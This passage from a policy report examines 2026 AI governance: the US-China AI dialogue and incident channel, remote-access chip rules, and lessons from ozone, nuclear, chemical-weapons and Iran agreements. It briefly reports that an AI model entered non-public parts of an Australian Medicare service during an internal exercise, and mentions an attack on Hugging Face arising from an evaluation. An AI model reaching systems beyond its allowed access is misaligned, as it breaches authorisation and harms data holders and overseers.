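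Japan and the United Kingdom could then ask the San Francisco working group on AI security to adopt whatever test formats the Paris signatories develop. The United States might accept the formats more readily that way, because it leads the working group and declined to join the Paris signatories.

The Chinese-led organisation is harder to judge. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July meeting at which experts noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about optics than clear commitments. The experts also worried that the organisation and Pax Silica would together encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

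### What separate agreements allow and prevent

Separate agreements let willing countries go ahead. Canada and Norway could promise to publish test findings without waiting for the United States, and India could join a supply chain group without accepting any rules on testing. If a trade dispute breaks out among the San Francisco signatories, the Paris signatories can carry on with their work, whereas in a package agreement one such dispute could end cooperation on all the commitments.

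But separate agreements make it hard to trade one concession for another. In the earlier example, states A and B would each have vetoed a different half of the package, so two separate treaties would both fail. Governments that negotiate each issue separately can therefore agree only on terms that each would accept without compensation. This may be one reason so many existing texts are shallow.

Penalties are also harder to arrange. The Paris signatories can't threaten to withhold American chips from a country that hides its test results. The United States could, but it hasn't signed anything that obliges other countries to publish results.

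Under separate agreements, a government that learned of a serious AI incident might have to describe it to the Paris signatories, to close allies and to the other members of the G7, each with its own definition of an incident. Experts at the July meeting warned that different methods of incident reporting could make it impossible to compare results across countries. Even within the United States, New York and California have already had to coordinate their definitions.

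### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The talks between the United States and China are the best current example of parallel tracks. Their presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and AI, trade and chips were at issue each time.

| Summit | AI | Trade | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI | Plans for a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment | About ten Chinese firms had US permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but none had received any |
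| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two more months of a trade truce | Trump refused to open up American AI to China |
| Shenzhen, November | A promise of more cooperation, and human involvement in military decisions | No start date for the tariff cuts | A new US rule on remote access came days before, and the H200 remained the best chip China could buy |

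The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in May 2024, but it produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. After that they held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the new talks in May 2026, he said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

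The AI and trade talks are not formally conditional on each other, but they share a forum. China's commerce ministry said the first new AI dialogue took place within the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Either official could therefore hint, without putting it in writing, that progress on one subject depends on the other.

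At the September summit, the presidents made the dialogue more regular. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet according to which the two sides will exchange views on AI risks and benefits and set up a bilateral channel for incidents. China also agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The coal commitment can be checked against trade statistics because it specifies a quantity and dates, whereas the AI commitments include no quantities and no dates except a deadline for the next meeting.

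Trump said the agreement would not slow American development. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### What they left undefined

The White House calls its talks with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls them the China-US AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said it respects the American wording, though it has not adopted it. The difference could matter if American officials came to use "super intelligence" only for the most advanced systems, because China might then expect alerts about accidents that the United States considers outside the agreement.

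The incident channel is the most concrete result, but its rules are missing. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the public documents still didn't specify who would staff it or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

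Governments would probably report some incidents through the channel even without clear rules. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the service had been Chinese, the US government would have had a strong reason to explain quickly that this was an accident and not an attack. Rules would matter most for accidents that stay inside a laboratory, because a government that reported one would reveal a weakness, and perhaps a new capability, that the other side might never have discovered.

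Testing was the other subject Bessent raised before the Shenzhen summit. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list testing.

The agreement on military AI is vague too. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later says that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A small drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. In the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi says even more broadly and vaguely that AI should always remain under human control.

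The two militaries also hold their own talks. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officials discussed maritime and air safety in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If an AI-controlled military drone caused a collision at sea, officials would have to choose between the military channel and the AI channel, and it would be better to settle that in advance.

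### How the talks survived new chip restrictions

Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted this practice. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Commerce dated the rule 15 November, but most reports date it to 16 November.

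The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' computing power. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. A data centre may also need permission for chips it already has if it starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit. The rule also requires licences for certain advanced computing goods going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

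Singapore's inclusion is awkward because it is a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the date on the Commerce Department's announcement of the rule. The rule doesn't break the declaration's weak promise on access for trusted partners, but it shows that Pax Silica membership gives little protection.

Bessent's Treasury Department helped write the restriction on China while he was preparing an AI dialogue with Beijing. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads that phrase as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

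China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi didn't cancel the summit. On 19 November the two presidents promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, though it's unclear whether that meeting took place.

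The AI talks therefore outlasted a serious dispute over chips, as one would hope from parallel tracks. But this was not a very hard test, because China gives up almost nothing by attending and had other reasons to stay on good terms with Trump. In the same Bloomberg article, republished by The Straits Times, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls and called Trump Xi's "best option". The talks might be less durable if they required China to open its data centres.

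As of 5 December 2026, the next test is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time this year, and AsiaOne reports that decisions on the tariff cuts and the trade truce appear to have been left to that meeting. The truce ends on 10 January 2027. The United States has narrowed the G20's agenda to a few economic priorities and has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). A broad G20 statement on AI safety therefore looks unlikely, although a bilateral US-China statement is possible.

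### Should chips be part of the safety talks?

American critics of the talks fear that China would use them to get chips. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden, says that in the earlier dialogue American experts wanted to discuss safety while their Chinese counterparts focused on export controls. He concludes that any talks should cover only AI safety, and that the United States should meanwhile keep the controls that preserve its lead (Tech Times, 2026). Trump expressed a similar suspicion after the September summit, saying that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress.

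*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two countries exchange technical best practices on shared risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons, without negotiating anything. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Because neither side would be negotiating, China couldn't demand chips in return for an agreement. Each country would send technical experts along with its senior officials.

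The Chinese case for treating the subjects together is that cooperation on AI won't last if the United States keeps adding restrictions. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that trade is the anchor of the relationship and should advance along with political stability. He wanted the United States to take concrete steps to undo the damage from the November chip rule.

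According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had argued in May that China could exchange incident reports and testing methods with the United States, but would not accept risk assessments that Washington defined alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI and cloud services, and six months later the United States restricted cloud services.

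Chinese experts differ on whether to seek a broad deal. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects, such as joint exercises and shared terms for AI risks. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a similar approach.

The record of the earlier talks gives McGuire's worry some support, but China's behaviour in 2026 complicates it. The United States allowed about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, and Beijing appears to have discouraged them from buying it. In November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips. China may still want better chips than the H200, or an end to the controls. But if it would rather develop its own industry than buy what the United States is willing to sell, offering more H200s won't do much to secure safety commitments.

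Narrow talks have a different weakness. If China is like state B, which wouldn't accept the safety standard without chips, talks that exclude everything China wants can produce only commitments that require no sacrifice from China. The results so far fit that description.

Tariff cuts might be safer to offer than chips, because they don't help a rival train models. The current arrangement is small, though. Even if it cut tariffs by ten percentage points on all $30 billion of goods, it would save exporters on each side at most $3 billion a year. That could be enough to secure regular incident reports, but not a slowdown.

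The incident channel should stay free of conditions. If it depended on the trade truce, and the truce collapsed in January, the two governments would stop warning each other just when they were most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

### One institution or many

Scholars disagree about whether a single organisation should govern AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of other international bodies. A central institution has more political power, avoids duplicated work, and makes participation cheaper for small countries, which can't send experts to a dozen forums.

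A central body may be slow and brittle, and it faces a choice between strict rules and wide membership. Brittleness matters a lot for AI, because a body that took five years to negotiate its founding treaty might end up regulating a form of the technology that no longer existed. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than having no central body.

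*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) describes climate policy as a loose collection of institutions and argues that such a collection can adapt more easily than a single treaty, both to different problems and to change over time. With separate AI agreements, governments could replace a poor testing standard without reopening the rules on chips.

Separate agreements can also let states choose whichever forum suits them, which scholars call forum shopping. A country that disliked strict incident reporting could join only the body with the weakest rules and still claim to be cooperating. A central institution can prevent this only if the important states belong to it, and the United States has already said it doesn't want one.

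*The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann et al., 2009) distinguishes arrangements whose institutions support one another, or at least cooperate, from those whose institutions conflict. The Paris and San Francisco declarations cover different subjects and could easily support each other. Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization are closer to conflict, especially if the State Department sends its draft letter telling members to choose between them.

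One expert at the July meeting thought the UN could coordinate existing institutions without creating new rules. Others doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. The incident channel gives them a chance to do that. If they agreed on a list of incidents that should trigger an alert, the Paris signatories could adopt it too, since they still have to align their own classifications.

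## Lessons from ozone, nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

Governments have combined technical, security and economic commitments before to deal with other dangerous technologies. Four agreements are especially useful comparisons for AI because under each, states gained or lost trade, technology or money depending on what they did about a hazard.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Iran nuclear deal (2015) |
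|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it combined | Limits on chemicals, trade bans and aid | No new nuclear weapons, civilian technology and a promise to disarm | Destruction of weapons, inspections and trade limits | Limits on enrichment, inspections and sanctions relief |
| What depended on what | Trade depended on joining or complying | Civilian technology depended on inspections, but disarmament had no such link | Trade in listed chemicals depended on joining | Sanctions relief depended on verified limits |
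| Who joined | 198 parties | 191 parties | 193 parties | Iran and six powers |
| Record | About 99% of the controlled substances phased out | Few breaches, one exit, and stalled disarmament | All declared stockpiles destroyed, but Syria went on using chemical weapons | Iran complied until a year after the United States left |

### How ozone negotiators turned a framework into binding limits

In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to study the ozone layer and share their findings. The convention didn't limit any chemicals, but it included a procedure for adding protocols, which governments used two years later to adopt the Montreal Protocol. That protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members also have to report their production and license their imports and exports, as the WTO's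 *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains.

The limits soon became stricter. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. In 1992, after reports that the ozone layer was thinning faster, they moved the deadline up to 1996, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*.

They could move that fast because the treaty has two procedures for changing its rules. The parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by adopting an adjustment, which binds every member without further ratification. They base adjustments on regular scientific assessments. They need an amendment to cover a new chemical, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, for example, added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and turned out to be powerful greenhouse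 gases. By September 2026, 174 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026).

An AI treaty could divide its rules in the same way. The parties could lower a limit on training computation by adjustment and add new subjects, such as the number of agents a company may run at once, by amendment. But they would have to meet more often. Ozone scientists publish their main assessment every four years. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate behind the MIRI draft, it would fall 81-fold between assessments.

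The ozone agreement was also unusually fast for a framework convention. Two academics proposed the tobacco convention in 1993, and it took effect in 2005, which McHardy (2021) calls record time in *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. The parties adopted a protocol against cigarette smuggling in 2012, and it took effect in 2018. If an AI framework convention took effect in 2028 and followed the same schedule, its first protocol would take effect in 2041.

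The parties to the tobacco convention also found a quicker way to deal with new products. When companies began selling devices that heat tobacco instead of burning it, the parties decided at a regular meeting that these were tobacco products and that the convention already covered them. Parties to an AI treaty could do the same for a new kind of system that didn't quite fit the treaty's definition of a frontier model, provided they had worded the definition broadly enough at the start.

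The Council of Europe's AI convention could in principle serve as the framework for a protocol on frontier models. But China hasn't signed it, and a protocol would have to deal with the convention's exemption for national defence. Writing about tobacco, McHardy points out that governments can often put the same rules into national law without waiting for a treaty. That advice seems to apply even more to AI.

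### Trade bans, late deadlines and a fund

*Article 4* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), the trade clause of the Montreal Protocol, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. It also required members to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs. A country that stayed out would therefore lose its foreign suppliers and customers.

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members, but its parties can exempt a non-member that obeys the limits and submits data to prove it, which makes the restrictions fairer. An AI agreement that restricts trade with non-members could copy this exemption. A country could then keep its trade by meeting the safety standard, even if domestic politics prevented it from joining. The exemption would also make the agreement easier to defend in a trade dispute like the WTO case over US restrictions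 on shrimp imports.

The ozone negotiators faced a problem like that of car brakes designed with an uncertified AI model, because a product could be made with CFCs without containing them. Factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards, for example. The treaty's trade clause required the parties to determine by 1994 whether they could feasibly ban imports of such goods. In 1993, they decided that a ban wasn't feasible.

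The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries easier terms. Under UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year could delay its compliance by ten years. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, which pays "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

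The trade ban and the fund applied to the same countries at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to this success. Each probably made the other more effective. A poor country that faced only the ban might have built its own CFC factories, and one offered only money might have held out for more.

The fund depends on donors, who decide every three years how much to give. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the fund had a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). This was a 28% cut,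 even though most people regard the treaty as a success. Countries that accept AI safety rules in return for computing power should expect similar shortfalls unless the agreement fixes the amounts in advance.

### What happened to countries that broke the ozone rules

Russia, Ukraine and several other former Soviet states missed the 1996 deadline. The parties could respond with measures ranging from aid and warnings to suspending a member's rights, and they relied mainly on aid combined with export restrictions. Russia closed its CFC factories in 2000, and donors paid part of the cost.

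This gentle approach suited countries that wanted to comply but couldn't afford to. It would suit an AI treaty member that had no money for a testing institute, but not one that was secretly training a banned model.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as a major source. The Chinese government then cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions fell again. Scientists could detect this breach of the ozone treaty without inspecting factories because the chemical drifts across borders and anyone with the right instrument can measure it.

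Atmospheric monitoring can also reveal mistakes in the rules. The parties had exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. According to KT Press, countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, also differ from the amount that atmospheric measurements imply.

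An exemption for AI research could grow in the same way, even if it looks harmless when laboratories run a few experiments. The July attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal evaluation, and the most capable models may do a large share of their work before release.

Even with these gaps, the treaty has had a measurable effect. The level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

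The size of the ozone hole is a much noisier measure. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). Scientists blame an unusually strong polar vortex for the 2026 hole's size and estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. The number of AI accidents in a year will probably be just as misleading. A treaty body would do better to track a measure closer to members' behaviour, such as the share of frontier models that independent testers examined before release.

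### Why AI is harder to restrict than CFCs

CFCs had substitutes that companies such as DuPont could expect to sell, so a ban gave them a new market when it ended the old one. Frontier AI has no equivalent substitute, because people want it for the same general abilities that make it dangerous. A narrow system for reading X-rays can replace one use of a general model, but a developer of general models would lose most of its business if governments allowed only narrow systems.

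No country expected better refrigerants to give it a military advantage. Giving up CFCs early lost a government only a little money, so even a modest trade penalty could change its mind. A similar penalty probably wouldn't change the mind of a state that is racing to lead in AI.

A few companies in a few countries made most CFCs, and even fewer make advanced AI chips. So a trade ban modelled on the Montreal Protocol might work best for chips and chipmaking machines, with a fund to help poorer members buy computing power from approved suppliers.

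### The nuclear bargain and its unequal halves

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return they are to have access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

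IAEA inspectors check countries' promises not to build nuclear weapons by keeping track of nuclear material. A plant that starts the month with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15 should end it with 105. If inspectors find only 97, the missing 8 kilograms are roughly what the agency considers enough for one bomb. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and surprise visits.

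Checking physical inventories against records, as nuclear inspectors do, would also work for AI chips, since a chip that leaves one data centre has to be somewhere else. It would not detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

Civilian and military uses are also easier to tell apart for nuclear material than for AI. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so an inspector can learn a good deal about a country's intentions from a sample. Inspectors have no comparable test to distinguish an AI model that repairs software from one that breaks into it.

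After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to add their own export controls. From 1992, its members generally sold nuclear equipment to states without recognised arsenals only if those states accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. This tied trade to inspections much more firmly than the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone had. In 2008, however, the group exempted India, which gained access to civilian nuclear trade while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. Chip exporters would face the same temptation to grant an exemption whenever a friendly country with a large market refused to join an AI agreement.

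The IAEA can't punish violations itself. Its board can only refer them to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The board has 35 members, 13 chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected with attention to geography. A similar board for AI would give more countries a say than MIRI's two-member council, and neither the United States nor China would have a veto until a case reached the Security Council.

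### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect.

The United States responded with the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for two modern reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The oil often came late, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to the bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it again announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security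 Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

Whether the freeze was a failure is debatable. It paused the plutonium programme for eight years, and North Korea might have built a large arsenal sooner without it. But both sides acted as if the deal might end, so each had a reason to hold something back.

A member can leave the NPT on three months' notice, and the treaty doesn't require it to give up anything it has learned or built. The MIRI draft would fix this flaw by requiring a departing state to surrender its clusters, although someone would have to force a state that refused.

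Timing matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons. More than 13 years passed between inspectors' first suspicions about North Korea and a nuclear test, which left time for several rounds of talks. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats needs at most a year to catch up. If an AI treaty referred violations to the Security Council, the response could easily come too late.

### The promise to disarm

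As their half of the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers agreed to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. But the treaty sets no deadline or target number of warheads, and no inspector checks their progress. If the other members are dissatisfied, they can withhold little short of leaving the treaty.

The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through agreements and unilateral cuts by the United States and Russia. But according to Wasil and colleagues, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, in 2023, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

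Three months later, the NPT's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of the treaty. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what had been dropped from the final draft's disarmament section, including the urgency of disarmament, criticism of countries that expand their arsenals, and a successor to New START. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure partly to the Iran war and partly to the five nuclear powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they could not assume others would keep their side of the treaty if they neglected their own.

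Unrelated disputes did much to prevent agreement at review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on language that faulted Iran, and Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. In 2022, Russia had objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian power station. When the United States proposed in 2026 to save the paragraphs on improving future reviews, China replied that members could not adopt only part of a package, and the members did not agree on those paragraphs either.

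The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remains in force, and most members still comply with its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds strong stated support for the treaty but weak follow-through. The ban is probably worth keeping for most members even if the nuclear powers don't disarm, because it also binds their neighbours.

Countries without frontier AI may one day get a similar offer, in which they refrain from building dangerous systems now and the leading states share benefits and restrain themselves later. They would be wise to ask for specific amounts and dates. An agreement could grant each year's inspection rights only after the leading states had delivered that year's computing power and opened their own laboratories to testers. The leading states would presumably resist this, as the nuclear powers have resisted deadlines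 for disarmament.

### Chemical weapons and inspections that protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and those that had stockpiles had to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects members' sites and helps members use chemistry for peaceful purposes.

By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, 16 years after the original deadline. It admitted inspectors throughout, so other members could see that it was slow rather than cheating.

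The Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade with non-members. Members can't sell them the chemicals on its two strictest lists, and can sell them those on a third list only with a certificate of peaceful use. Some of these chemicals have large civilian markets. When the US Senate was debating ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry warned that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports. The warning was credible because foreign companies could supply the same customers. Buyers of the best AI chips have fewer alternatives, so an AI agreement with similar trade limits would put less pressure on the United States to join.

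Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection goes ahead only if both the United States and China approve it, so either can block one by not acting.

The host can still protect its secrets through what the convention calls managed access. It may cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors enter only a few rooms that they pick at random, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address their concerns in some other way. These procedures could work for counting chips or checking that a cluster is off. They would be less useful for finding out what a running cluster is computing, since the evidence is on the computers that the host would want to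 log off.

In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared that a search that found nothing would embarrass them, or that the accused country would demand an inspection in return. An AI treaty could avoid some of these problems by having inspectors visit a few randomly chosen sites each year, so that a visit wouldn't amount to an accusation.

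The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen without inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed system of checks, partly because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies could raise the same concerns at least as strongly.

### What happened in Syria

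In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened military strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a plan that Russia and the United States had negotiated. By June 2014, ships had carried about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country. Disarmament on this scale during a civil war was remarkable, and it relied on a threat from outside the treaty.

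Syria hadn't declared its entire chemical weapons programme. Investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin again in 2017 and had dropped chlorine on several towns. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end the mandate of the joint UN team that had assigned blame. In 2018, the OPCW's members gave the organisation its own power to name attackers, by a majority vote that Russia couldn't block. In 2021, they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office.

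The Syrian government was gassing its own citizens, so it is unlikely to have worried about losing its vote in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It had more reason to worry about the United States, which fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the sarin attack of April 2017. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate with OPCW inspectors.

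The members could get around Russia's veto because a second body could act by majority vote. An AI treaty might similarly give technical findings to a body where no state has a veto, even if penalties stay with the great powers. Most AI models are more like chlorine than sarin. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that cities use to purify water, and no treaty could ban it or count every tonne, so the convention forbids using it as a weapon. Inspectors can verify that a banned stockpile is gone, but they usually discover misuse of a common product only after it happens.

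### The Iran deal and the problem of a partner that leaves

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium, removed two thirds of its installed centrifuges and accepted extensive inspections. In return the other countries lifted many of their economic sanctions, but only in January 2016, after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the main steps.

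The negotiators designed the uranium limits to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb. American officials estimated that this time was two to three months before the deal and would be about a year under it. The response window in Gan's model is the same idea. It helped that inspectors could measure enrichment directly and that the physics of centrifuges didn't change from year to year. The equivalent period for AI would shrink whenever somebody found a better algorithm.

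The deal also included a way to reimpose UN sanctions on Iran. If any other party complained of a serious breach, the Security Council had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, and the sanctions would return. Russia therefore couldn't use its veto to protect Iran the way it had protected Syria.

The Iran nuclear deal had no equally effective clause for a breach by the side providing the benefits. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying. Wasil and colleagues list the administration's objections: the nuclear limits were too weak, and the deal covered neither Iran's ballistic missiles nor its part in regional conflicts. Negotiators had left those subjects out because including them might have made a deal impossible, but the narrower deal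 was easier for a new president to reject.

The other parties stayed in, but they couldn't replace what Iran had lost. The United States threatened to sanction any foreign bank or company that dealt with Iran, and most European firms chose to keep their business in the United States. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to handle trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it.

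Iran kept complying for about a year, then began to exceed the limits step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than the 3.67% the deal allowed. Iran was in the same position as state B in the earlier example, which had lost its chips but was still paying to meet the safety standard. Even perfect inspections gave it no reason to continue.

The United States has similar power over AI. A partner that accepted inspections in return for computing power would be relying on every future president to keep the deal. It could ask for a binding treaty with a notice period, which would be harder to abandon than a political deal that the Senate never approved. It could also ask for the computing power to be located in a third country that had promised to keep it running unless an independent body found a breach. Both would help, though American chipmaking is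 so important that Washington could probably still stop the supply of new hardware.

China would be less exposed than Iran was because it could retaliate. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore give each country something to lose by leaving.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In August, Britain, France and Germany used the Iran nuclear deal's penalty clause, and UN sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. At the NPT conference that May, the American delegate complained that Iran was refusing to give inspectors access and information. Inspectors had been getting much of this when the United States left the deal.

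## Statistical evidence on treaty design

The ozone, nuclear, chemical weapons and Iran agreements differ in so many ways that comparing their four histories can't show which feature affected their outcomes. Statistical studies try to isolate the effect of a feature by comparing many treaties, or many countries under one treaty.

### The largest review of treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to pool their results. Those 82 contained 199 estimates for 53 treaties, and the reviewers judged only two of the studies to be at serious risk of bias.

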